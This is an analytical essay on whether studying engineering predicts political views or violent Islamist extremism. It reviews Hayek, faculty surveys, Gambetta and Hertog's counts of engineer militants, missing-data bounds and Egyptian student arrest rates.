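# Does technical training shape susceptibility to ideology, and what does it mean for AI labs?

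## What the question is and how it can be tested

Social scientists have asked since the mid-twentieth century whether a person's field of study is related to their political and religious ideas. Most of their work concerns ordinary opinions, such as what professors think of a war or what students think of the poor. A smaller part concerns extremism and focuses mostly on engineers. Engineers are prominent in some extremist movements, above all among violent Islamists, where they are far more numerous than their share of graduates would suggest. This runs against the common expectation that a technical education protects against dogma by teaching students to measure, to calculate and to give up a design that fails.

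The question has recently been extended to the people who build advanced AI and those who try to make it safe, who come mostly from technical subjects and often hold unusual beliefs about the future. The findings about engineers can't be applied directly to them, because doing so treats three claims as one: that a discipline supplies more of a movement's members than one would expect, that studying the discipline caused the attraction, and that a belief common among technical people is mistaken. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a movement may have many physicists because it recruited them through a university club, rather than because studying physics attracted them to it, and a belief that most physicists share may be true.

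### Opinion, membership and violence

An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how society works and should be ordered, which a group holds and uses to guide action. The term is neutral, and liberalism is one example. A totalizing worldview is an ideology that claims to explain nearly everything and to override other duties and loyalties. A violent extremist is a person who uses, plans or materially supports violence for an ideological cause.

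The word "materially" in that last definition excludes people who only approve of violence. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security defined violent extremists as individuals who "support or commit" ideologically motivated violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) objects that this wording groups people who merely approve of violence with those who carry it out, and so makes the enemy about a hundred times larger. It cites polls in which at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam is often or sometimes justified. The number who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds.

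McCauley and Moskalenko therefore draw two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about the cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. People do not have to climb either pyramid step by step, and a high place on one does not imply a high place on the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, while others join in violence for revenge, status or love of someone already involved. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), they still defend the separation, citing questionnaire studies in which willingness to engage in legal activism and willingness to engage in illegal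 violence are distinct dimensions.

Radical attitudes and behavior are distinct, but holding radical opinions makes violence more likely, though still very unlikely. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) pooled 127 studies of factors associated with radical attitudes, intentions and behavior. They agree that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs turn to violence, but they also point to strong correlations between the attitudes and the behavior.

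Membership is also a separate outcome, because a person can belong to a movement for years, give it money and live with other members without ever approving of violence or committing it.

The choice of outcome can change which disciplines seem linked to extremism. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent radical Muslims from the same Western countries. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have gone to university and to have studied the humanities or arts. The groups are small, and the profiles of the terrorists rest on court records and news reports. Still, counting degrees only among the radicals would have pointed to a different discipline than counting them only among the terrorists. Survey research also shows why the outcomes should be kept separate. In *A comparison of individual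 needs and support of violence*, Helbling, Jungkunz and Osenbrügge (2025) found that radicals, extremists and fundamentalists in Germany, Great Britain and the Netherlands had similar backgrounds but differed strongly in how far they justified political violence.

### Hayek's engineers

The best-known early statement of the idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended competitive markets against central economic planning. In *Planning, Science, and Freedom*, a 1941 article in *Nature*, he complained that scientists and engineers were supporting and even leading the movement for planning. He gave the full argument in *Engineers and Planners*, a part of his 1952 book *The Counter-Revolution of Science*.

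Hayek's argument starts from the engineer's daily work. Someone who designs a bridge has one goal, a fixed supply of materials and a blueprint that settles every step in advance. Within that project, the engineer's knowledge is complete, or seems so. But the price of steel is set outside it, and a change in that price upsets the plan. Nothing in the engineer's training explains the change, so the engineer resents it as irrational interference. Hayek adds that the engineer's "technical optimum" often ignores scarcity, because it is just the method one would choose if capital were unlimited or the interest rate were zero.

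Hayek thought that nobody could know enough about a society to plan its whole economy the way an engineer plans a bridge. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as where a machine is standing idle this week. It is scattered among many people, and prices pass it on in condensed form. He thought that studying history, literature or law gave students some practice in seeing an order that nobody had designed, and that a purely scientific or technical education did not. He therefore expected the more active minds among the technically educated to develop "a passion for imposing on society the order" that they could not see was already there.

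This is a claim about a training effect, a change in a person's views or habits of thought caused by studying a field. It is weak evidence, because Hayek reasons from the nature of engineering work without surveying any engineers, and he is writing about socialism, not terrorism. He also doesn't consistently treat training as the cause. He says that people have a strong instinct for conscious control and that it is even stronger in scientists and engineers, but that instinct could just as well lead a young person to choose engineering.

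### Ladd and Lipset's professors

Twenty years later, the political scientist Everett Ladd and the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset analyzed a 1969 survey of just over 60,000 full-time American faculty members, including 4,382 engineers and 1,707 physicists. They reported in *Science* in 1972 that academic field divided faculty politically better than any other variable they had examined.

The details of the study conflict with Hayek's view that scientists and engineers have much the same kind of mind. In a news item on the study, *Survey finds physicists on the left*, Physics Today reported that 70 percent of physicists thought the police had not acted reasonably in curbing the demonstrations at the 1968 Democratic Convention in Chicago, against 59 percent of mathematicians and 41 percent of civil engineers. Physicists stood slightly to the left of professors as a whole. So technical people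 were not one political bloc in 1969, and the engineers did not look like the natural recruits to socialism that Hayek had in mind.

Ladd and Lipset suggested that fields differed because subjects that prize originality attract or reward critics of the existing order, while close ties to business encourage a subject's members to support that order. In the previous year, 10 percent of chemists had received support from private industry, compared with only 2 percent of physicists. When the magazine asked whether physicists would turn conservative if they came to depend more on industry for money, Lipset doubted it, saying the matter had more to do with "the kind of people that are involved". This explanation is called selection: people with certain traits or views choose a field, so the difference exists before the training. The survey could not show whether he was right, because it questioned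 professors only once, long after they had chosen their field and trained in it. It also measured opinions about public questions, which are very different from extremism.

In *Education and Political Attitudes*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2026) replaced the old list of disciplines with a scale. They asked graduates in the United States and the Netherlands how much their course had emphasized each of 16 cultural, communicative, economic and technical skills. A field's score is the share of that emphasis that went to cultural and communicative skills, averaged over the people who studied the field and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In surveys from the United States and ten European countries, people from higher-scoring fields tended to hold more liberal views on redistribution, immigration, gay marriage and many other issues. This association was about as strong as the one for level of education,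 and sometimes stronger. People from high-scoring fields were also much less willing to endorse political action outside the law.

Their explanation is more psychological than Hayek's. Some fields teach students to explain what happens to people by their circumstances, others by their character and effort. A student who has learned to see poverty as the result of circumstances will probably judge welfare, immigration and crime differently. But the experiments that Hooghe and colleagues cite put engineering and applied science students in the middle, between social scientists who blame the system and business students who blame the person. If that is right, the habit of assigning causes cannot by itself explain why engineers in particular would stand out. Blaming the system also does not obviously make people more moderate, since revolutionaries do it too.

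Hooghe and colleagues also found that field of study did not predict how interested people were in politics, whether they voted or took part in other ways, or how warmly they felt toward a party. They note that recent studies that follow the same people over time do find that field has a causal effect on attitudes. This distinction matters a good deal for extremism, because field may affect people's opinions while something else entirely determines whether they become committed to them.

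### Five explanations

Selection and a training effect are the most obvious explanations, but three others don't require any special "engineering mind".

One explanation is blocked careers. It rests on relative deprivation, the frustration of receiving less than one was led to expect, whatever one's absolute position. In a country that promised engineers they would lead its development, an engineer who drives a taxi has more to resent than a driver who never expected other work. The newest general evidence gives this idea mixed support. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and compared twelve known correlates of willingness to use violence for a cause. The sense that one's group suffers discrimination was consistently associated with that willingness, as were moral excuses for violence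 and an obsessive attachment to the cause. The sense that one's group is worse off than it should be, also among the twelve, did not show the same consistent association. The survey recorded people's level of education but not whether their careers had disappointed them, so it is only indirect evidence about blocked careers.

Another explanation is that movements seek out people with skills they need, such as making explosives or running secure communications. The remaining explanation is that membership spreads through friends. Early members bring in people they already know, and students mostly know others in their own faculty. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, whose work McCauley and Moskalenko summarize, traced 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that family and friendship links were key to how they became involved. Some adopted the ideology only after joining.

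These explanations lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What one should find if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | New students in different fields already differ, and the gap stays about the same until they graduate | New students in every field hold much the same views |
| Training effect | Students who start out alike grow apart, and more so the longer they study | The gap is as wide in the first week as in the last year |
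| Blocked careers | The excess appears where jobs fell short of promises, and doctors and other graduates of prestigious subjects share in it | The excess is as large where engineers easily find good work |
| Recruitment for skills | Engineers do the technical jobs, and groups with simple weapons have few of them | Engineers lead and administer, or join groups that have no use for technology |
| Spread through friends | Each cell draws on its founders' faculty, so the favored subject varies from group to group | The same subject is in excess in many groups that grew up separately |

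More than one of these explanations may apply to the same movement. A small difference in who founds a group, whatever its cause, can grow large once the founders recruit their classmates. A temperament that engineers have before university may do no harm until jobs become scarce.

### Over-representation and base rates

All of this assumes that there is over-representation to explain. A group is over-represented in a movement when its share of the movement is larger than its share of the population from which the movement recruits. Suppose a country has 10 million graduates, of whom 1.8 million, or 18 percent, are engineers. Suppose also that 1,000 of the graduates are extremists, and that 438 of those, or 43.8 percent, are engineers.

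The odds that an extremist graduate is an engineer are 438 to 562, or about 0.78. Among all graduates, the odds are 1.8 million to 8.2 million, or about 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.5, the usual measure in this literature. Comparing shares instead, 43.8 percent against 18 percent, gives a ratio of about 2.4. Both ratios describe the same thousand extremist graduates, so it helps to check which one a researcher is using.

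Neither is much use for judging a single engineer. That requires the base rate, which is how common extremists are in the whole population. Here it is 1,000 in 10 million graduates, or 1 in 10,000. The rate is about 1 in 4,100 among engineers and about 1 in 14,600 among other graduates. A police force that watched every engineer would be watching 1.8 million people, of whom only 438 were extremists, and it would miss more than half of all the extremists. Such a poor predictor would not be unusual, since Wolfowicz and colleagues found that background characteristics tend to have the weakest links with radicalization of the kinds of factor they compared.

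The same arithmetic limits how large an effect the training could have had. If engineers in the invented country became extremists at the same rate as other graduates, there would be about 123 extremist engineers, so the excess is about 315. Even if engineering courses caused all of those extra cases, they would have turned about one engineer in 5,700 into an extremist.

The odds ratio also depends on which graduates the extremists are compared with. Violent extremists are mostly young men, and in many countries so are engineering students. If all 1,000 extremists were men and engineers made up 30 percent of male graduates, comparing the extremists only with male graduates would lower the odds ratio from 3.5 to 1.8. Members who joined in groups also did not decide independently, so forty engineers who followed the same roommate into a movement are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty.

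## Engineers among violent Islamists: the Gambetta and Hertog study

The shares of 43.8 and 18 percent in that example come from a real study. Since the early 1980s, writers on radical Islam had remarked that many militants seemed to be engineers, but nobody had counted them systematically. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who had worked on the Sicilian Mafia, and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, a specialist on the Arab Gulf states, set out to count them. In their 2009 paper, *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, they tried to establish whether engineers were really overrepresented and then which explanation fitted best.

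### The count in Muslim countries

Gambetta and Hertog compiled a list of 404 people of 30 nationalities who belonged to violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Marc Sageman's study of the international jihad supplied 126 of the names, and another 75 came from a list of people involved in attacks such as the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the September 11, 2001 attacks. Another 81 belonged to the Palestinian Islamist movement Hamas, and 34 were Egyptian militants whom the sociologist Saad Eddin Ibrahim had interviewed in prison in the late 1970s. The rest came from smaller groups in the Middle East and Asia. The sample is not random, and could not have been, because nobody knows how many violent Islamists there are.

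Gambetta and Hertog found some information about the education of 284 of the 404 violent Islamists in their sample. Of those 284, 196 (69 percent) had entered higher education, whether or not they finished, at a time when enrollment in the Arab world was about 12 percent. Gambetta and Hertog knew what 178 of the 196 had studied. Of those 178, 78 had studied engineering. Islamic studies was the second most common subject, with 34, and medicine had 14.

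The researchers also found enrollment figures for men in twelve countries, home to 169 of the 196 militants with higher education. With each country weighted by its number of militants, engineers made up 18.0 percent of male students, compared with 43.8 percent of the militants whose subject was known. That is an odds ratio of about 3.5, as in the invented country. Because the comparison is with male students, the ratio is not simply a result of most engineers and most militants being men.

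Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* (2016) reported a much larger multiple, with Islamist extremists from Muslim countries 17 times as likely as the general population to have an engineering qualification. The figure is this high because these militants are more likely than the general population to be graduates, and the graduates among them are more likely than other graduates to be engineers. Only the second difference concerns the choice of subject. An article on the study in The Independent described the probability of a Muslim engineer becoming a violent Islamist as "minuscule", though two to four times as high as for other graduates.

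### The Western sample and the 2016 book

Gambetta and Hertog then collected the names of 265 citizens or residents of Western countries who had carried out or plotted attacks in the West, in 36 plots up to the end of 2006. Education was known for only 54 of the 265, although most had received intense media coverage. Of those 54, 33 had been to university, and the subject was known for 22. Thirteen of the 22 (59.1 percent) had studied engineering, and four more had studied natural sciences. With a sample this small, the true share of engineers could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent, even if the 22 were drawn at random.

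Gambetta and Hertog enlarged both samples for their 2016 book *Engineers of Jihad*. The new counts appear in *مهندسو الجهاد* (Gambetta and Hertog 2016), the Arabic translation of their *Foreign Affairs* article. The odds ratios below are calculated from the shares, and the 2009 Western row uses the comparison share from that article.

| Sample | People | Subject known | Engineers | Engineers' share | Comparison share | Odds ratio |
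|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim countries, 2009 | 404 | 178 | 78 | 43.8% | 18.0% | about 3.5 |
| Muslim countries, 2016 | 497 | 207 | 93 | 44.9% | 11.6% | about 6 |
| West, 2009 | 265 | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 16.2% | about 7.5 |
| West, 2016 | 344 | 71 | 32 | 45.1% | 16.2% | about 4 |

The odds ratio for the Muslim countries rose from 3.5 to 6 mainly because the comparison share fell, which the article gives for the population as a whole and not for male students. The engineers' share hardly changed, so the rise isn't evidence of a stronger effect in the larger sample. Against the old comparison share of 18 percent, the new sample's odds ratio would be about 3.7. The Western comparison isn't limited to men either, so the ratio of 4 is probably too high. The Western share of engineers also dropped by 14 points once there were 71 known subjects instead of 22, which suggests that the first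 figure was partly due to chance.

### What the missing records could hide

All these shares leave out people whose education is unknown. This omission biases the shares unless those people resemble the ones whose education is known, which nobody can check. *Studying Terrorism Empirically* (Safer-Lichtenstein, LaFree and Loughran, 2017) showed how much can depend on missing data, using a database of 1,473 political extremists who had radicalized in the United States. Among those whose employment status was known, 80 percent of the unemployed had taken part in or planned violence, compared with 56 percent of the employed, but employment status was missing for 61 percent of the database.

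Their remedy, which comes from the economist Charles Manski, is to calculate the lowest and highest results the missing records could produce, without guessing what they contain. These limits, called no-assumption bounds, ran from 3 to 99 percent for the unemployed extremists and from 21 to 84 percent for the employed. They overlapped so much that one could not tell from the data alone which group was more violent.

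The count in Muslim countries does much better on the same test. Education is unknown for 120 of the 404 people, and the subject is unknown for another 18 who were students. If all 138 went to university and none studied engineering, 78 of 316 students, or 24.7 percent, were engineers. That is still above 18 percent, although the odds ratio falls to about 1.5. If all 138 were engineers, the share would be 68.4 percent. Even if all 404 people had been to university, which is known to be false, the 78 engineers would make up 19.3 percent.

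The larger sample gives nearly the same minimum share of engineers. According to a summary of the book on the website New Age Islam, education is known for 335 people, of whom 231 had higher education. If the 162 people whose education is unknown all had higher education and none were engineers, the 93 engineers would be 23.7 percent of 393 people.

In the first Western sample, the finding disappears in the worst case. Education is unknown for 211 people, so there could be as many as 244 graduates or students. If only 13 of them were engineers, that would be 5.3 percent, far below the 16.2 percent among Western graduates generally. The upper bound is 96.3 percent. This range is too wide to show whether engineers are overrepresented, so the Western result depends on what one assumes about the 211.

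Gambetta and Hertog believe that most of the people whose education is unknown had no degree. The gaps are spread evenly across the groups, and the researchers see no reason why reports would mention higher education for some members of a cell and not for others. About a fifth of the sample had a criminal background. The researchers also found the occupations of 38 people whose education they could not trace, and none had a professional job. If they are right, the only serious gap is the 11 students whose subject is unknown, and the engineers' share is at least 13 of 33, or 39.4 percent.

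The reasons do not have to hold for everyone.

The excess of engineers disappears only if about 80 of the 265 people had been to university, which would mean that 47 students went unrecorded and none of them were engineers. Those 80 would be 30 percent of the sample, which is conceivable given that enrollment in Western countries is 43 percent. In the enlarged Western sample, the excess disappears only if about 198 of the 344 people, or 58 percent, had been to university. That is hard to believe of a group with so many petty criminals and dropouts, so the later Western figure is more credible than the earlier one.

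The bounds account for missing information about people on the list, but they cannot correct for militants left off it. Gambetta and Hertog accept that the list probably omits low-level members, who were probably less educated, but they see no reason why it would overrepresent any field of study. Yet they also note that many engineers in Hamas hold senior management positions. If engineers become prominent more often than other members, any list of known militants will overrepresent them.

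### Peaceful Islamists

To test whether engineers are drawn to Islamist politics in general, not only its violent forms, Gambetta and Hertog gathered data on 585 people in non-violent Islamist groups in eight countries. These people included 88 members of parliament from Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood and 353 founders of Jordan's Islamic Action Front. The sample had 59 engineers and 88 people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or basic science, fields about as prestigious as engineering in these countries.

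Engineers made up 40.1 percent of the people with elite degrees in the peaceful groups and 77.2 percent (78 of 101) in the violent groups. Doctors and scientists seem to join Islamist movements readily but seem seldom to join the violent ones. Cherif (2016), reviewing the book, quotes figures of 38.8 and 69.4 percent, apparently from the same comparison with larger samples.

This result is important because doctors and engineers in the Middle East had both passed through demanding selection and later struggled to find suitable work. But the violent and peaceful Islamists are not well matched. Most of the peaceful ones are politicians or party founders, and parties may well prefer respected local doctors as candidates. The fairest comparison is probably with 59 prisoners from the Syrian branch of Hizb ut-Tahrir, since no voters or party officials had picked them. They included 10 engineers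 and 17 people with other elite degrees, which fits the general pattern, though the numbers are small.

The book describes engineers as less likely than other militants to defect. Cherif objects that many engineers who were violent Islamists later turned to peaceful politics, such as Hamadi Jebali, who spent 15 years in jail for presumed terrorism and later became prime minister of Tunisia.

### Friends and bomb-makers

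Gambetta and Hertog reject friendship networks as the main explanation because engineers turn up in too many separate groups. Even on a strict reading, their sample contains four clusters that developed independently: North Africans, Southeast Asians, Palestinians and international Arab jihadists. Engineers are prominent in all four. In an interview with the political science website Good Authority, Gambetta and Hertog added that most of the networks had emerged before the internet and without direct connections to each other.

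Gambetta and Hertog accept that friendship probably increased the number of engineers within each cluster. This weakens the statistics somewhat, because their significance test treats every militant as a separate case. Independent clusters can also share a cause unrelated to the engineers' temperament. If Islamist student groups were strongest in the medical and engineering faculties in several countries, for example, they would have reached more engineers in each of them. *Engineers of Jihad* recounts that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, gave a journalist a campus tour in 1974, when he was a medical student in Cairo, and boasted that the Islamist movement had recruited most successfully in those faculties.

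The data do not support well the common explanation that terrorists need engineers to make bombs. Among engineers whose role in a group was known, Gambetta and Hertog found that 15 percent made bombs and 26 percent handled communications. The figures for other graduates were similar. Most attacks used simple technology, and a former soldier or car mechanic may be better at building a bomb than an engineering graduate. The Irish Republican Army, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were very destructive, although they recruited largely from poorly educated and working-class people.

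Gambetta and Hertog overstate slightly when they write that they found "no evidence at all" of groups selecting recruits for technical skills. The same paper cites a British intelligence dossier, described in *The Sunday Times* in 2005, about recruiters on campuses who looked for people with technical and professional qualifications, particularly in engineering and IT. They take this to mean that recruiters wanted a certain kind of character. A jihadist training manual supports that reading, since the qualities it lists are discipline, obedience, patience and intelligence. But the dossier fits a search for skills at least as well. It is safer to conclude that some groups did look for technical people, but that this cannot explain the many engineers who did no technical work.

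### Evidence for a mindset

If people who study engineering tend to share an outlook, it should also be visible among engineers who have nothing to do with Islamism. The best data Gambetta and Hertog could find came from a 1984 Carnegie Foundation survey, which sent questionnaires to 9,968 American college and university teachers and received 5,057 replies. Gambetta and Hertog looked only at the men.

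Among engineers, 57.6 percent called themselves moderately or strongly conservative, compared with 51.1 percent of economists, 33.5 percent of natural scientists and 18.6 percent of social scientists. Engineers were also the most likely to call themselves religious. They stood out most for combining the two, with 46 percent both conservative and religious, compared with 34.6 percent of economists, 24.9 percent of doctors, 21.8 percent of natural scientists and 11 percent of social scientists. After allowing for age, family and some measures of academic success, engineers' odds of being both were seven times those of social scientists.

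The sevenfold figure can mislead because it compares engineers with the field where the combination was rarest. In the same analysis the figure for economists was 4.2, so the engineers' odds were only about 1.7 times those of the economists. The religious difference is also smaller than the paper's phrase "by far the most religious group" suggests. Engineers scored 66.5 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for economists and 58 percent for teachers of arts and humanities. The share who were deeply religious was slightly higher in the arts and humanities than in engineering.

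Professors' views are weak evidence of what young militants think, so Gambetta and Hertog also used a 1969 Carnegie survey of students. Among male undergraduates, 16.5 percent of engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 14.3 percent in economics and business and 6.3 percent in the social sciences. The ranking was the same among students in their first four semesters. They conclude that people with these views choose engineering, and that the courses do little to change those views. They draw on Hayek's argument about the engineer's wish to impose order to suggest what the courses might add.

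Outside the United States the pattern nearly disappears. A 1998 international survey covered 2,816 people in 16 mostly Western countries and recorded their occupation instead of their degree. Engineers were no more religious than other graduates, and they were not significantly further to the right. However, 13.9 percent of engineers were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9.4 percent expected if the two traits were unrelated. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was the only such result among several occupations, which makes a fluke more likely. Gambetta and Hertog say it is enough for their purpose, because they need only a minority of engineers to be unusual, but it is very weak evidence for a mindset that is supposed to operate everywhere.

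A conservative American professor is also very different from a jihadist, and Gambetta and Hertog connect the two by comparing ideologies. In their account, radical Islamists want what the far right wants, which is a unified society under a strong leader, with fixed roles and a return to a lost order. The near absence of engineers from most violent left-wing groups fits this idea. They conjecture that engineering appeals to people who dislike ambiguity, which later became one of three personality traits in their book. In one of their examples, engineers in Turkey's Islamist parties told the sociologist Nilüfer Göle that technical and logical methods would reveal the "one best way" to solve social problems. Those engineers were peaceful, so an engineering mindset, even if it exists, would need something else to turn it toward violence.

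### Blocked careers and the Saudi exception

Gambetta and Hertog argue that this other factor was mostly the job market. In much of the Middle East, engineering was among the hardest subjects to enter, and "engineer" was a title of honor. Governments expanded technical faculties and told students that they would modernize the country. Then development stalled in the 1970s, and oil prices collapsed after 1982, around the time many of the militants in the sample were at university. Good jobs became scarce and often went to people with connections. Students who had won their places on merit had particular reason to feel cheated, and repressive governments left them few peaceful ways to oppose the system.

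The timing supports this account. According to Gambetta and Hertog, until the 1970s engineers were a small and prosperous elite with little interest in opposition, and teachers and lawyers dominated the Islamist groups. Engineers appeared in radical groups when their prospects worsened. The theory also explains why so many militants in the Muslim world were graduates, whatever their subject. In the enlarged samples, 46.5 percent of militants from the Muslim world had been to university, compared with 25.2 percent of those in the West, where a degree was more likely to lead to a good job.

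Fazeli (2020), in a review of *Engineers of Jihad*, finds a flaw in the Western half of that comparison. Muslims in Western countries have less education on average than their fellow citizens, and according to the book, the militants' education broadly matches that of the communities they came from. If so, graduates are not unusually rare among Western militants compared with those communities, and their low number doesn't show whether good jobs keep graduates out of extremism.

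Individual cases don't settle the matter either. Gambetta and Hertog describe Abdul Subhan Qureshi, an Indian computer engineer whose salary quadrupled in three years before he quit to devote himself to religion, and who was later wanted for the 2006 Mumbai train bombings. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in 2009, was the son of a rich Nigerian banker and had only just finished his engineering degree. Faisal Shahzad, who left a car bomb near Times Square in 2010, was unemployed and bankrupt, but he may have lost his career because he was becoming radical.

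Saudi Arabia comes closest to an experiment on whether blocked careers push engineers toward violence, because it produced many militants but had plenty of jobs for engineers. Private companies repeatedly asked the government to train more technical graduates, and the human resources manager of a large Saudi bank told one of the researchers that engineers were the bank's first choice as recruits. If blocked careers are the cause, engineers should be no more common among Saudi militants than among Saudi graduates in general.

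Gambetta and Hertog found few engineers among the Saudis in their sample. Of the nine whose subject of study was known, one was an engineer. The political scientist Thomas Hegghammer had data on eleven more Saudis from an insurgency inside the kingdom, and one of them was an engineer. Among the 25 people involved in the September 11 attacks, one of the 15 Saudis was an engineer, compared with seven of the ten others.

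Two engineers among 20 is a small number, but informative. If engineers had made up 44 percent of educated Saudi militants, the chance of finding two or fewer would have been less than 1 in 700. If they had made up 18 percent, the expected number would have been three or four, so finding two would not be surprising. Most educated Saudi radicals had studied Islam instead, and the researchers told Good Authority that those graduates had very poor job prospects there. The subject with the worst job prospects thus supplied the most radicals, as the theory predicts, although students of religion might be drawn to a religious movement whatever their prospects.

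The Saudi case also poses a problem for the other half of the argument. Gambetta and Hertog explain the engineers in Western plots by mindset alone, because engineers in the West had not suffered a collapse in their prospects. Saudi engineers had not suffered one either, so if mindset alone were enough, they too should have been overrepresented. One possible explanation is that the engineers' share depends on how many other graduates join. A large number of frustrated Islamic studies graduates would lower that share even if Saudi engineers were as susceptible as engineers in London. But this is a guess, and a sample of 20 people is too small to test it.

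### What a degree reveals, and where religion comes in

Under the mindset explanation, choosing to study engineering is a clue to someone's personality. Fazeli doubts this is true in the Middle East, where class, gender and family expectations strongly affect what people study. He has known many engineers there who were devoted to poetry. Some of the engineers in the sample might have become poets or historians if they had been free to choose.

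The researchers' own account of blocked careers strengthens this objection. The more that prestige and exam results push able students into engineering, the weaker the degree is as evidence of their taste for order. The best reply is the comparison with doctors, since prestige drew students into medicine too, and doctors were much less prominent in the violent groups. That difference might come from temperament, but it might also come from the work itself, or from doctors finding jobs more easily when the economy declined.

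Other reviewers complain that the book covers religion too little. In a 2017 review for Reading Religion, Benjamin Crace finds it extraordinary that a book on jihadists never quotes the Quran or the Hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. He thinks promises of paradise may explain more than a "rather nebulous" need for closure. A 2018 review in Middle East Quarterly also wants more on radical Islamist ideology, and complains that the book compares it with the far right without properly defining left or right.

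Doctrine surely helps to explain why these men fought for an Islamic state rather than another cause. It does less to explain why engineering students joined more often than medical students, who heard the same promises of paradise. To explain that difference, the critics would need to show that engineers heard more of the doctrine or found it more convincing. Gambetta and Hertog touch on the second possibility when they cite the French political scientist Olivier Roy. He observed that Islamist intellectuals with a scientific education saw in science the coherence of a world made by one God, and distrusted the social sciences for breaking up that unity. An engineer who reads scripture that way may be responding both to the doctrine and to his own liking for order, and we can't separate the two using only a record of his degree.

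## Arrested students in Egypt and Islamic State entry forms

Gambetta and Hertog mostly counted militants who had become publicly known, which may have inflated the engineers' share. Two later sources cover far more ordinary members. One is a list of students arrested in Egypt after the 2013 military coup. The other is a set of forms on which the Islamic State, the jihadist group that took over large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, registered recruits as they entered Syria.

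### Arrests by faculty

In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Muhammad Mursi, who came from the Muslim Brotherhood. His supporters protested in the streets and on campuses, and the police arrested many of them. The Brotherhood kept records of these arrests as evidence for the International Criminal Court, including a list of 1,719 undergraduates.

In *The Educational Contexts of Islamist Activism* (2017), the social scientists Ketchley and Biggs identified the faculty of 1,352 men on this list and compared them with 582,549 male undergraduates enrolled at Egypt's public universities and at al-Azhar, its historic religious university. They left out women, whom the police seldom arrested. They counted each faculty at each institution separately, such as engineering at Cairo University, for a total of 348. Dividing their arrest counts by their enrollment counts gives the following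 arrest rates.

| Faculty | Men arrested | Male students | Arrests per 1,000 | Minimum entry grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 89 | 14,880 | 6.0 | 96–97% |
| Science | 93 | 21,102 | 4.4 | 83–95% |
| Medicine | 96 | 23,496 | 4.1 | 97–99% |
| Engineering | 273 | 75,044 | 3.6 | 93–98% |
| Education | 88 | 25,834 | 3.4 | 50–91% |
| Business studies | 268 | 130,145 | 2.1 | 71–88% |
| Literature | 35 | 47,208 | 0.7 | 50–76% |
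| Law | 56 | 100,774 | 0.6 | 50–61% |
| All faculties | 1,352 | 582,549 | 2.3 | 50–99% |

Engineering students made up 20.2 percent of the arrested men and 12.9 percent of the male students, an odds ratio of about 1.7. Ketchley and Biggs could not identify the faculty of another 335 arrested men, but even if none studied engineering, the engineers' share would still be 16.2 percent. So engineering students were over-represented, though much less than among the violent Islamists, where the odds ratio was 3.5 or more.

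Engineering students were, however, arrested at about the same rate as other science students. Egyptian pupils choose between a science track and a literature track two years before their final school examination, and about half of all faculties, including engineering, medicine, pharmacology and agriculture, admit only those who took science. The police arrested 3.9 of every 1,000 men in the science-only faculties other than engineering, slightly more than in engineering, and 1.7 of every 1,000 in the remaining faculties.

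An arrest is an imperfect sign of activism. Student groups estimated that the police had rounded up as many as a third of the detained students at random (Al-Monitor, 2014). Random arrests make the detainees more like the student body as a whole, which shrinks any real difference between faculties. If a third of the arrests on the Brotherhood's list were random, the engineers' odds ratio among the other detainees would be about 2.1.

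### Separating engineering from grades and science

Engineering students in Egypt have usually taken science at school and earned very high grades, so the raw arrest rates can't show whether engineering, science or grades matter. Ketchley and Biggs used a regression to separate the three. Their model assumes that a faculty with twice as many male students should have twice as many arrests, other things being equal. It then multiplies the expected number of arrests by a factor for each characteristic of the faculty, such as its minimum grade, whether it requires science, whether it teaches engineering and whether it belongs to al-Azhar. Fitting the model finds the factors whose predictions come closest to the actual arrests in all 348 faculties. A factor, or rate ratio, of 1 means that the characteristic makes no difference once the model has allowed for the others.

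The rate ratio was 1.01 for engineering, 1.78 for faculties that require science, and 5.70 for al-Azhar. Raising a faculty's minimum grade from 60 to 90 percent multiplied the expected arrests by about 1.6.

The figure of 1.01 for engineering multiplies the 1.78 that applies to all science faculties, so the model still predicts more arrests per student in engineering than in a non-science faculty with the same grade requirement. For an engineering faculty that requires a grade of 95 percent, it predicts about three times as many arrests per student as for a non-science faculty in the same university that requires 60 percent. Grades contribute a factor of 1.7 to that difference, the science requirement contributes 1.8, and engineering itself adds almost nothing.

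Engineering was hardly distinctive even before Ketchley and Biggs controlled for grades, although they stress that it stops being distinctive once they do. Its rate ratio was 1.14 without grades in the model, which could easily be chance, and 1.01 with them. Adding grades made more difference for the medical sciences, whose rate ratio fell from 1.69 to 1.43. Judging by the standard error of engineering's 1.01, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.35, so the data are compatible with a small engineering effect but not a large one.

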